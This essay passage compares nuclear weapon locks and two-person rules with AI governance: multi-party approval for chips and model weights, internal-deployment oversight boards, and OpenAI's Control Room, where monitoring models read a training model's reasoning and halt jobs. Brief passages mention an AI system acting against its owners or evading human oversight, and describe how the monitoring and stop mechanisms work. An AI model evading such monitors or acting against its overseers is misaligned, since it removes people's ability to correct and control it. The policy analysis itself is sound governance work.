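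It is unclear whether anyone tried to break the locks. The Russian military and the CIA reportedly noticed Ukrainian attempts to interfere with the command system in 1993, but Sinovets and Budjeryn caution that Russia may have spread such reports to put pressure on Kyiv. Anatoliy Lopata, the chief of Ukraine's General Staff, said nobody had ever asked his staff to plan for taking control. Ukraine was nearly bankrupt, and a feasibility study estimated that an independent control system, an enrichment plant and a warhead factory would cost $3 billion. Ukraine also feared sanctions and the loss of Russian fuel for reactors that supplied about 30 per cent of its energy. Sinovets and Budjeryn argue that Ukraine's leaders hardly thought about nuclear deterrence. They wanted compensation and security guarantees.

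Ukraine's case is the nearest there has been to a test of Wiesner's warning that no device could fully stop a foreign power from using weapons it had taken over, and the outcome is consistent with it. The locks made the weapons useless at first, which gave the other governments time to offer Ukraine something better than breaking the locks.

### Whose centre it is

Russia kept most of the Soviet command system after 1991, but its presidents changed who guards them and who runs their telephones. Yeltsin broke up the KGB and put his bodyguards, his communications and the wartime bunkers under separate agencies. Vladimir Putin, a former KGB officer, returned some of the KGB's former functions to its main successor, the FSB, but kept the bodyguards, the leadership's communications and the bunkers under agencies that answer to him. Tsypkin judged in 2004 that cutting off Putin's phone lines would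 not be easy.

This fixes the weakness that the plotters exploited at Foros, but it also removes part of what hindered them. In 1991 the KGB, the General Staff and the service commanders each controlled something the others needed, and the plotters could not get them all to cooperate. A president who controls his own guards and communications, and who appoints the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, has much less to fear from any of them. He also has less reason to expect them to refuse an order. Russia may still require a second briefcase for a launch, but the president chose the people who hold the other two.

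The system seems to protect the centre against its own crews. After the Soviet collapse, the briefcases began to fall into disrepair and a few silos or regiments wrongly reported that they were in "combat mode", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*. The main system could still prevent an accidental launch. At times it dropped into a neutral state and could send no commands, which was safe in peacetime but would have been disastrous if Russia had needed to retaliate.

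Moscow now relies on the same kind of control in Belarus, where both governments say Russia has deployed battlefield nuclear weapons since 2023. Ukrainian Prism's *Putin and Lukashenko's Nuclear Blackmail* notes that Moscow formally retains operational control, although Belarusian officials have said they are ready to use the weapons if necessary.

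## Sharing nuclear locks with rivals and new nuclear states

An unauthorised launch anywhere could start a wider war, so it was in the United States' own interest for its rivals' weapons to be locked too. Since the early 1960s it has shared the basic idea of the coded lock with the Soviet Union, secretly helped France, and worked with Russia on protecting warheads. It refused to give locks to China and Pakistan.

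American officials have raised four main objections to helping rivals and new nuclear states lock their weapons. Expert advice can look like a reward for building a bomb. A government that trusts its locks may keep more weapons assembled and spread them more widely. Modern locks sit inside the warhead, so explaining one may reveal how the rest of the weapon works. And the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the help a nuclear state may give others.

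### Agnew's case and Feaver's reply

Harold Agnew, who had proposed the lock after his tour of NATO bases, thought every new nuclear state should get one. In October 2005 he told the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project that the United States had been wrong to answer the Indian and Pakistani bombs with sanctions. He would have told both governments that they had joined the nuclear community and taken on its responsibilities. He would also have warned them that without locks, "some sergeant" really has the weapon, not the country's leader.

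Peter Feaver, the political scientist known for the always/never dilemma, has replied that a new nuclear state's weapons are safer unassembled. Nobody can steal a working bomb from a depot that holds only parts, and the guards there cannot fire one. The Soviet Union relied on a similar protection in the early years of its nuclear arsenal, when it stored warheads away from the missiles. A lock might persuade a government that it could safely give up this protection.

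Agnew's recollections lend some support to Feaver's worry. He remembered one exception to the military's opposition to locks, Air Force Major General John D. Stevenson. Stevenson had to keep his weapons under close guard in a few places, and locks let him disperse his forces without worrying that someone would use a weapon. Agnew told the story in the lock's favour, and dispersal was a real advantage for a commander expecting an attack on his airfields. But according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American policymakers feared this effect in Pakistan. They thought that better control over launch would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which would raise the overall risk.

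Feaver's advice works only while the weapons stay in pieces. A government that expects war will assemble them and send them out, and by then it has no time to design a lock. The safest arrangement would therefore be to store the parts separately in peacetime and have a lock on each weapon once crews assemble it. Agnew and Feaver's real disagreement is about whether a government with good locks would keep storing the parts separately.

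### What the treaty forbids

The NPT, in force since 1970, recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. In Article I, these five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any other state make or acquire them.

The treaty was an obstacle for Agnew twice. Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997, recounts that Agnew visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982 and brought home a Chinese request for help with permissive action links. Energy Department officials refused, citing the treaty. Their reading was strange because China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, is one of the five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, and the promise not to help applies only to other countries.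 A lock is also neither a weapon nor control over one. American secrecy law would have been a sounder reason to refuse.

In 2005 Agnew suggested to Linton Brooks, who ran the agency in charge of the American weapons laboratories, that the United States help India and Pakistan. Brooks told him the department's lawyers had ruled it out under the treaty. Agnew thought this ridiculous, since neither country had signed. The lawyers had a better case here, because America's promise in Article I covers help to any state outside the five, whether or not that state has joined.

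Agnew could have argued instead that a lock doesn't help anyone make or acquire a weapon they already have. That is surely true of a padlock on a storage crate. It is less clearly true of a lock designed into a warhead, because advice on fitting the lock is also advice on building the next warhead.

### Ding's four cases

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding tried to explain why the United States shared its technology in some cases and withheld it in others. He compared four episodes using archives and 20 interviews.

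| Recipient | Years | What was at issue | Result | Relations with the United States | One of the NPT's five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | The basic idea of a coded lock | Shared | Main enemy | No treaty yet |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex locks | Withheld | Neither ally nor open enemy | Yes |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex safety and security technology | Shared | Former enemy | Yes |
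| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex locks | Withheld | Under sanctions, then a partner after September 2001 | No |

Ding's theory starts from how much of a technology people can pass on in words. The early lock can be described in one sentence as a switch in the weapon that closes only when someone enters a certain number, which is kept somewhere else. A competent engineer can design a version from that description without learning anything about American warheads.

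The later locks depend much more on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Narang (2020) describes the modern lock as integral to the design of the warhead. An adviser would have to either learn where a lock could fit in the recipient's weapon, which the recipient would hate to reveal, or explain how American designers had solved the problem. The two sides' engineers would have to work together for a long time, and their governments would have to believe that neither was using the work to spy. Ding argues that this trust comes from earlier scientific contact, so even rivals can share complex safeguards if they have had that contact, while friendly governments without it fail.

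The recipient also has reason to fear a foreign lock, because it might contain a hidden way for the supplier to disable the weapon. A government that can't take the lock apart and understand it can't rule this out. A government avoids this problem if it learns only the idea and builds the lock itself.

### A speech in Michigan

The United States shared the idea of nuclear locks with the Soviet Union almost entirely by talking about it. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan in December 1962. Americans also described them to Soviet counterparts at a meeting in Chicago and at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of informal meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, write that both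 countries saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

The United States had barely begun to use the device it was recommending, as Kennedy had ordered locks for nuclear weapons in Europe only six months earlier. The idea may have been easier to share because there was little American experience to protect.

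It is much harder to say whether the talk changed anything. Coded locks reached Soviet weapons well after the first warheads, and Moscow had its own strong reasons to control its commanders. The American offer of 1971 suggests that someone in Washington thought there was still something to share. Ding's cases show when the United States was willing and able to share, but they are weaker evidence that sharing made the recipient's weapons safer.

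### Russia and China in the 1990s

After the Soviet Union broke up, American and Russian weapons scientists began working together directly. The Americans were afraid that warheads, bomb materials or unpaid experts might go astray, and Congress paid for a large programme to secure them. A 1994 agreement covered exchanges on warhead safety and security. Because Russia already had coded locks, the comparison with China and Pakistan is a little loose.

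China is the hardest test of Ding's theory. RAND, drawing on the same history, blames the failure there on a lack of earlier engagement, but Hecker describes a great deal of it. Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, began linking Los Alamos with China's weapons scientists in 1978. In 1982 Agnew wandered freely around the test site. In 1988 Yang brought a delegation to Los Alamos that included Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb. In 1990 a party from Los Alamos visited Lop Nur and several weapons laboratories. When Hecker went to the main laboratory in October 1994, his hosts gave him a list of subjects for joint work and were particularly interested in the safety and security of the weapons.

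That interest was worth taking seriously because the Los Alamos visitors concluded that China had built its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The designs apparently did not rule out a significant nuclear yield if the high explosive accidentally went off at one point.

Such contact can create suspicion as well as trust. Agnew asked the Chinese scientists he met to write their names and universities in his notebook, and he later said this was very useful to the people at home who monitored such things. The Chinese knew that three of the five visitors in 1990 worked in or with American intelligence analysis. American officials worried about Chinese spying and about China's links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

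The State Department therefore limited the new programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Hecker complains that the scientists lost the close ties they had built with the weapons designers, although the permitted work went well enough. In June 1998 the two countries spent a week near Beijing demonstrating methods for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. In 1999 a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs, and the cooperation collapsed.

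Hecker has a stake in this story because his laboratory ran the exchanges and was then accused of lax security. Still, the dates and visits he reports show that scientists on both sides knew one another well. Confidence was missing higher up, among officials in Washington who had never been to Lop Nur and didn't necessarily trust their own laboratories either. This fits Ding's theory if the trust that matters is that of the officials who approve the sharing. But in that case, a history of friendly visits between scientists is a poor guide to whether a government will agree.

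The refusal may not have kept the locks from China for long. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues told the Energy Department that Russia might already have helped China with them.

### Other ways to explain the pattern

Friendship explains very little about how the United States shared nuclear locks. The Soviet Union got the idea at the height of the Cold War, while Pakistan was refused the locks just as it became an important partner against al-Qaeda. Danger alone doesn't explain the pattern either, since Pakistan was refused even though many federal nuclear experts considered its arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists.

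The Non-Proliferation Treaty could explain a US refusal to share locks with Pakistan but not with China, because Article I does not stop the United States from advising another of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. The treaty was no obstacle in 1962 because it did not yet exist. Lawyers may have cited it partly because that was easier than saying the United States did not trust the other country.

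Fear of revealing secrets fits all four cases fairly well, since the simple lock contained few secrets and the complex ones many more. Ding's own argument includes this point, so the doubtful step is the last one, that scientific ties explain why Washington treated Russia and China differently. Washington had other reasons to distinguish them. The collapse of the Soviet state had frightened Congress into spending money, while alleged Chinese espionage made any exchange a political liability. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, and Ding's theory seems strongest in explaining why Washington could share the simple lock with a rival but not a complex one.

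### Secret help to France

The United States also quietly helped France. President Charles de Gaulle had taken France out of NATO's military command in 1966, but in 1970 President Nixon decided to assist its nuclear forces. In a March 1971 memorandum, summarised in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, considered help with advanced computers, ballistic missiles and nuclear safety. He suggested limited assistance with computers and missiles.

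That November, Rogers (1971), in *Cable from William P. Rogers to American Embassy Paris*, relayed a letter from an American defence official named Foster to his French counterpart, Blancard, on exchanging information about nuclear safety. It detailed the procedures and systems involved. Three years later, Walsh (1974), in *Memorandum from John B. Walsh to the Secretary of Defense*, reviewed missile aid and the safety talks together and described where both might expand. American help with French nuclear safety was therefore part of a programme to strengthen an ally's arsenal, which makes it a doubtful model for sharing with a rival.

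Declassified papers confirm that the Americans used a method called negative guidance, according to WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*. French scientists described what they were trying, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. This let the Americans help without handing over a design, but it required the French to describe their own work in detail, which few rivals would do.

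The arrangement came to light in 1989, when the Princeton professor Richard Ullman wrote that it had almost certainly broken American law. The White House confirmed that it had shared some nuclear weapons information since 1972 but denied breaking the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. Ullman thought the cooperation had strengthened NATO's deterrent. Papers released in 2011 showed that the help had begun much earlier than he had realised (History News Network, *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance*, 2011).

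### What Pakistan received instead

American officials debated giving locks to Pakistan after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of September 2001. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a New York Times story that describes atomic scientists arguing for sharing the locks and State Department officials arguing that it was illegal. Some officials feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, a concern that had also counted against sharing locks with China. Pakistanis suspected that American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch", so Pakistan might have rejected even an American offer.

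The United States instead helped Pakistan with almost everything around the weapon. Sanger and Broad (2007), in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms*, put the cost at almost $100 million over six years. The aid included training for Pakistani staff in the United States and a security training centre in Pakistan that was still far from working, according to Reuters' *U.S. helps Pakistan protect nuclear arms*. The Columbia Journalism Review (2007) reported that the programme was so sensitive that the New York Times had held the story for three years at the White House's request.

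Pakistan's Foreign Office called the report distorted and exaggerated. It described the cooperation as learning from other countries' best practices and insisted that its "red lines" had always been clear, according to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007). Because Pakistan was reluctant to reveal details of its arsenal, the Americans could not easily tell how much their money had achieved.

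The aid also came with no limit on the size of the arsenal. New America Foundation's *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* estimated that three reactors near Khushab could together supply plutonium for at least a dozen new weapons a year. Pakistan was competing with India and would probably have built the reactors anyway, so this doesn't show that the aid caused the growth. But any hope that security assistance would lead Pakistan to show restraint was disappointed.

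Pakistan now says that it has coded locks of its own, along with rules requiring two or sometimes three people to act together. Formal control belongs to the National Command Authority, a committee of civilian and military leaders under the prime minister. Its army-led secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, looks after the weapons. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 added a commander of the National Strategic Command, who must come from the army and be recommended by its chief. The locks may stop lower-ranking soldiers from using a weapon without permission, but they were never likely to restrain the generals.

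Western analysts long believed that Pakistan stored its warheads apart from its missiles, or even in components, much as Feaver would advise. The Nasr, a short-range missile that Pakistan first tested in 2011 for use against advancing Indian troops, will make this harder because it has to be near the front and ready quickly to be useful. Withholding American locks did not keep Pakistan from moving in this direction. Pakistan's own locks may have made the step seem safer, but the threat from the Indian army is enough to explain it.

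### A "Permissive Action Link for AI"

People who want the United States and China to cooperate on AI often cite the nuclear lock as a precedent. Jason Matheny, now RAND's president, has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He was earlier a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up. The commission's 2021 final report urged Washington to discuss the dangers of AI-enabled weapons with Russia and China and to develop international standards for testing and using them. Matheny's phrase is attractive because it suggests a safeguard that makes a rival's system easier to control without making it more powerful, so the leading country would benefit from giving it away.

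In a January 2025 commentary on this precedent, RAND said that the United States may again want to make its competitors safer for its own benefit, and that experts should get to know one another now so that they can cooperate later. But RAND thinks it may be safer to avoid technical matters altogether, because many AI safety methods also make the systems more useful. For example, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a model to give answers that people rate highly, but the same method can instil American values or the Chinese Communist Party's. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also be used to train it to carry them out.

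RAND also applies the objection from the Pakistani case to AI. Sharing safety methods, the "seatbelts and brakes", could help Chinese organisations move faster and more dangerously, for instance by putting slightly safer but still unreliable AI into weapons. RAND accepts that China's researchers will find most of these methods anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months might matter if progress speeds up.

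McNaughton gave away the technical idea itself, whereas RAND prefers to share ways of managing risk, agreed definitions of dangerous behaviour, and incident reporting. China may have more to teach about incident reporting, as all three of its AI regulations then in force required some form of it.

Bucknall and colleagues are more willing to consider technical work, which they assess by its risks. Joint research might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software that both countries use. They conclude that verification (ways for a country to check a rival's claims about its AI systems) and shared protocols for safety work are probably suitable areas for joint research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes further and lists sharing safety and security research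 among the ways the two governments might build trust.

### Simple and complex safeguards

Ding's distinction is more useful for AI than the lock itself. Some AI safeguards are simple in his sense, because one country can describe the idea and another can build it without further help. Examples include multiparty approval for copying a model's weights and a requirement to report serious incidents. A country could announce either in a speech, and a rival could adopt it without installing foreign technology. The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi to leave nuclear decisions to humans is simpler still, since it involves no technology.

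Methods for examining how a model reaches its answers are more like the complex lock. Researchers pursue them to make AI safer, but RAND notes that in a few cases they have led to more efficient model designs. Tests for whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon are even harder to share, because a good test contains some of the knowledge it is meant to protect. An American expert sharing such a test would face the same problem as one advising China on where to put a lock.

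Chips that enforce limits on their own use would raise almost the same problem as in Pakistan's case. If American firms made the chips and American engineers designed the limits, a Chinese buyer would wonder whether Washington could switch them off. Bucknall and colleagues favour verification devices as a subject for joint research, but these could raise the same suspicion once someone wanted to install one in a rival's data centre. Designing them together would help because each side could examine the device before relying on it, which was not possible with a lock inside a secret warhead.

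The simplest way to share safeguards is to publish how they work. Lewis mentions a friend's article, written after Pakistan's 1999 military coup and published that year, which argued that the United States should declassify basic information about the locks. Publishing avoids the awkward question of who deserves help, and recipients don't have to trust a device built by another country. AI researchers already publish a great deal, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. Chinese developers use that method routinely, so there is no longer a decision to make about sharing safeguards like it.

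Scientific ties between the United States and China are also better than American ties with Pakistan were, and perhaps better than those with the Soviet Union in 1962. American and Chinese scientists write papers together more often than scientists from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the United States' most frequent foreign partner in AI safety research. Official contact is much more limited. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and they held a dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) treats statements like the declaration as a starting point for choosing narrower topics.

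If Ding's theory is right, the joint papers should make complex sharing easier. But Hecker's experience is a reason not to count on them, because his colleagues' friendships did not survive a spy scandal in Washington. NTI (2026) reports that official cooperation on nuclear security has since broken down again. In July 2026, experts from outside government met instead, at a nuclear security centre near Beijing that the two countries had opened together ten years earlier.

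## Shared approval for AI model weights and large computing jobs

The proposal closest to the nuclear precedent would put the lock in the chips that AI runs on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways governments could steer AI by controlling computing power, describes chips that would run the riskiest jobs only after several parties had approved them. The paper calls this idea speculative and suggests that only extreme scenarios might justify it. Its 19 authors, five of them then at OpenAI, say they differ widely on which of the paper's ideas would be desirable.

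### How a signed job would work

The paper gives only the principle. In practice it would probably work like this:

1. A government or treaty body decides which jobs need approval, such as training runs above a certain size, and who the approvers are. Sastry and colleagues suggest regulators, independent auditors or an international body.
2. The developer tells the approvers what it plans to run.
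3. Each approver who agrees signs the job with a private cryptographic key.
4. The chips check the signatures and start work only if every approver has signed.

The signatures would cover one particular job, so a developer could not get approval for a harmless run and then use it to start a different one. But engineers adjust long training runs and restart them after faults, so the approvers would have to sign again each time or approve a looser description that left room for changes.

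Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links (PALs) as precedent and describe them as locks that need several authorised people to open them. But a PAL opens for anyone who has the code. The requirement for a second person comes from the two-person rule, so the proposal combines the two controls. It also adds authentication through public-key signatures, which Bellovin found no sign of in any nuclear lock that entered service.

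The approvers would also have a harder task than a launch crew, because someone approving a training run would have to judge whether the run was too dangerous, while a missile officer checks only whether an order is genuine. Most of the paper's own objections follow from this difference.

Shared approval would prevent a single developer from imposing a risk on everyone else, but it would also give each party with a veto great influence over the technology. Sastry and colleagues point out that well-meant vetoes in other fields have blocked useful projects, including some that would have served the vetoes' own goals. An approver might also withhold approval to get something unrelated in return.

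The other difficulty is that approvers can't judge a run without knowing a good deal about it, and some of the details may be trade secrets or personal data. Each added approver increases the risk of a leak. Sastry and colleagues hope that zero-knowledge proofs might help. These are cryptographic methods for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and a developer might use one to prove that a run stayed below an agreed size. But they work only for statements that can be expressed mathematically, and "This model will not help anyone build a weapon" can't be.

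The paper also warns that attackers, or an AI system acting against its owners' wishes, could use a remote off-switch to disable computers that people depend on. Intruders could misuse some nuclear locks in a similar way, by entering wrong codes until the weapon disabled itself.

### Three approvals out of five

The chip that Sastry and colleagues propose would require every signature. Many shared-approval systems require fewer, such as three of five, so that one person can't block approval by being absent or refusing.

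Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five approvers wrongly agrees to a dangerous job 10 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, there are ten ways for exactly three of them to be wrong, five ways for exactly four, and one way for all five. The chance that the job passes is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9 per cent. A single approver would have passed it 10 per cent of the time. If all five simply follow the same boss, however, they are right or wrong together, and the figure goes back up to 10 per cent.

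The table adds the opposite mistake, on the assumption that each approver also wrongly refuses a safe job 10 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Dangerous job passes | Safe job blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 10% |
| All five must agree, judging independently | 0.001% | 41% |
| Three of five, judging independently | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Three of five, but one always agrees | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| Three of five, but two always agree | 27% | 0.1% |
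| Three of five, all following one boss | 10% | 10% |

An approver who always agrees might be a friend of the developer or someone whose key the developer has stolen. With two such approvers out of five, the system performs much worse than one honest person deciding alone.

Approvers with different bosses can still make the same mistakes, because they may all rely on the developer's description of the job or use the same AI model to summarise it. Suppose a job needs approval from three of five people, each of whom would wrongly approve a dangerous job 10 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, a dangerous job passes about 0.9 per cent of the time. If in one case out of five they all follow the same source, which is also wrong 10 per cent of the time, the figure rises to about 2.7 per cent.

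A developer can also improve the odds of approval by resubmitting a refused job, much as someone can keep trying codes on a lock with no limit on wrong guesses. If the approvers judged each submission afresh, a developer who submitted the same dangerous job ten times would have about an 8 per cent chance of getting it approved at least once. Real approvers would probably know about the earlier refusals, but only if the system recorded them.

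Any three of the five approvers can also block a safe job by refusing, and three rivals of the developer, or three agencies of one government, might do so on purpose. When all five must agree, one refusal is enough to block the job, and this rule produces the 41 per cent in the table even when nobody acts in bad faith. Absence has the same effect as refusal. If each approver is reachable 90 per cent of the time, at least three are available 99 per cent of the time, but all five only 59 per cent.

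### What engineers have built since 2024

Nobody seems to have built a chip that requires several signatures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 ways of using hardware to monitor or restrict AI computing and found no prototype of such a chip. Ansari's open questions include how to manage the keys, what to do when a signer doesn't respond, and who should sign.

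Most of the work has been on chips that need a digital licence from one authority, a simpler design than shared approval. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares this kind of licensing to Secure Boot, a common feature of personal computers that checks a signature on the machine's basic software before starting it. The paper describes research on licensing for AI chips as being at an early stage.

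Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, explain how such a licence could work offline. Each chip would get a fixed allowance of computation, and its owner would need a new licence when that ran out. Refusing to renew the licences would then pause computing on those chips. They cite an estimate that a version using only the chip's built-in software could be ready within a year, but a well-equipped owner might tamper with that software or forge a licence. They also warn that if limits apply chip by chip, a developer could split one large run into many small ones that each stay within the limit.

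*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) partly addresses the worry about vetoes. In its scheme, authorities could sign certain jobs as safe in advance, such as running one particular model with specified safeguards. The chips would always allow those jobs, so no approver could later block them. But nobody could withdraw the permission if the safeguards turned out to be weak. The scheme would also exempt small groups of chips, because people with bad intentions could almost always find that much unrestricted computing power elsewhere.

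Locks would apparently take up little space on a chip. Ansari cites a design that scatters 10,000 tiny locks across a processor, each checking licences independently. Together they would use less than one per cent of the transistors on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Time is a bigger problem. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Chips already sold would stay unlocked in the meantime, much as some American bombs in Greece or Turkey apparently still had no locks 12 years after Kennedy ordered them fitted. Ansari adds that the plan depends on a few firms making nearly all advanced chips, and that this may not last long enough.

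Al Ramiah and colleagues also describe model locking, in which the chips encrypt a model's weights during training. Several parties could hold the decryption key jointly, so nobody could release the model unless every party agreed. This would help against theft and hasty release, but the developer could still misuse the model on its own machines. Preventing that depends on controls inside the company.

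### Two people for the weights

Companies can use existing software to require shared approval for access to model weights, and here the two-person rule has come closest to ordinary practice. The main danger is that someone will copy the weights, since a thief needs only one copy.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would require two authorised people to approve operations on model weights and on the keys that protect them. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND researchers devised for protecting weights, and it is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. The standard takes its dual-authorisation rule from NIST, the US standards agency. At least one of the two people must be a specially designated custodian, and software should enforce the rule, for instance by splitting a key so that neither person holds all of it.

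Under the standard, a second person is particularly important because private companies can't vet their staff well enough to stop a sophisticated adversary from placing someone inside. But weak vetting also makes the second person less reliable. If a company's screening lets through ten times as many willing thieves as the Air Force's would, and staff are paired at random, then pairs of two thieves become a hundred times as common. NIST therefore suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people don't always work together. The Air Force usually kept Minuteman partners together because it wanted crews that could launch quickly. A company seldom needs to copy a model's weights in a hurry, so it can rotate its staff, though NIST mentions emergencies in which waiting for a second person would be dangerous.

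OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists "multi-party approval" among the controls that protect its unreleased weights, along with encryption, monitoring and detailed logs. It doesn't specify how many parties must approve or which actions need approval, so outsiders learn about as little from it as from a nuclear state's claim to have a two-person rule. OpenAI's security audits, in which outside firms test whether controls work as the company describes them, provide somewhat better evidence. These audits can show that a second approval is normally required, but they are less likely to show whether the approvers look carefully at what they approve.

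Approvers can judge a request to move model weights more easily than a request to start a training run. An engineer can see that a colleague wants to move the weights to an unfamiliar machine, but even experts may disagree about whether a training run is too dangerous.

The rule covers only people who handle the file. Employees can use an unreleased model through the company's own interface without a copy of the weights. For these employees, OpenAI's framework mentions a list of authorised staff, regular reviews of that list, and limits on and monitoring of how much they use the model. An employee who wanted the model's help with something harmful would take this route, and none of those measures requires a colleague to agree first.

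### What the internal-deployment primer took from the Air Force

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer on companies' internal use of AI models, for Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. They expected companies to keep their best models for their own staff for longer and longer, where rules written for public products would not cover them.

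The primer takes very little from the nuclear rules. In one clause, it suggests that companies draw inspiration from the dual-control systems for nuclear weapons, citing two Air Force documents from 2013 and 2020. The same sentence mentions Amazon's cloud service, which sells hardware that guards cryptographic keys and can require a set number of named people to approve an operation. The primer draws much more of its argument from American rules on dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides, which give regulators a say before a product reaches the market.

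The military rule's requirement that each person know the task well enough to catch the other's mistakes would have helped most. A company could adopt a two-approval rule in an afternoon, but it might need months to find and train a second person who understands the job and is free to object. Stix and colleagues recommend training and security clearances for staff who use the most capable models.

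The primer also applies shared control to the models themselves. AI systems now write much of the code at AI companies, so the primer suggests limiting how much critical code a model may write by itself and requiring review and authorisation before anyone uses that code. This is in effect a two-person rule in which one of the two is an AI model. It works only if the human reviewer can keep up with the model, and a company that wants speed will be tempted to have another model do the review.

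Most of the primer's proposals concern two new bodies, a team inside the company and an oversight board. The team would test a model before staff could use it and report to the board. The board would decide whether to allow internal use, by whom and for what purpose, and the team would switch on access only after the board approved. The company could appoint outside experts to the board, or government officials could sit on it once the models mattered to national security.

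Stix and colleagues admit that an independent board is only as strong as its legal position, because someone else may be able to overrule or disband it. Their example is OpenAI's former board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees and investors revolted, and within days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had the formal authority, but the company could not easily run without the people who opposed its decision.

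### Who can overrule the safety reviewers

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The question is whether anyone in these reviews has a veto.

Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The advisory group can inform the decision but not block it, which is roughly how General Milley described his own role. The board committee is more like Congress, which can object to what a president has done but doesn't have to approve it first. Neither body's approval is required, although executives who reject written safety advice leave a record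 that could embarrass them or help a court.

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties under a Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so regulators can compare what the company does with what it wrote. But the framework covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model evades human oversight. OpenAI can also change the document. Its legal department manages revisions, presents important changes to the board committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and publishes them within 30 days of the update. The public might therefore not learn that OpenAI had relaxed a rule until several weeks after the change took effect.

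In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no frontier training run using reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, should continue without structured safety documentation. The company eventually aims to produce a safety case, a full argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. It accepts that AI is still too unpredictable for such rigorous arguments. Even so, the documentation it proposes is close to what Sastry and colleagues' approvers would need to read. A company that already writes such documents for its own managers could show them to an outside approver with little extra work, though secrecy would be the main obstacle.

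### A halt within 35 seconds

Starting a dangerous job should take several people, but it makes sense to let one person stop it. Minuteman missiles worked this way. A prompt launch took votes from two crews, but any other crew could cancel a single vote.

OpenAI's system for stopping jobs, Control Room, connects all the company's research jobs that run a model and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes the process. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of a model in training, and raise an alert or pause the job depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission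 and blocks the request if it doesn't. A temporary store of earlier permissions causes the delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system works again. This is fail-safe in the sense that Narang uses for nuclear forces, and OpenAI applies this rule to all its frontier research. The company can accept that a fault might stop its research for an afternoon. Strategic Air Command set its own locks to zeros because it would not accept the risk that a fault might stop a missile launch.

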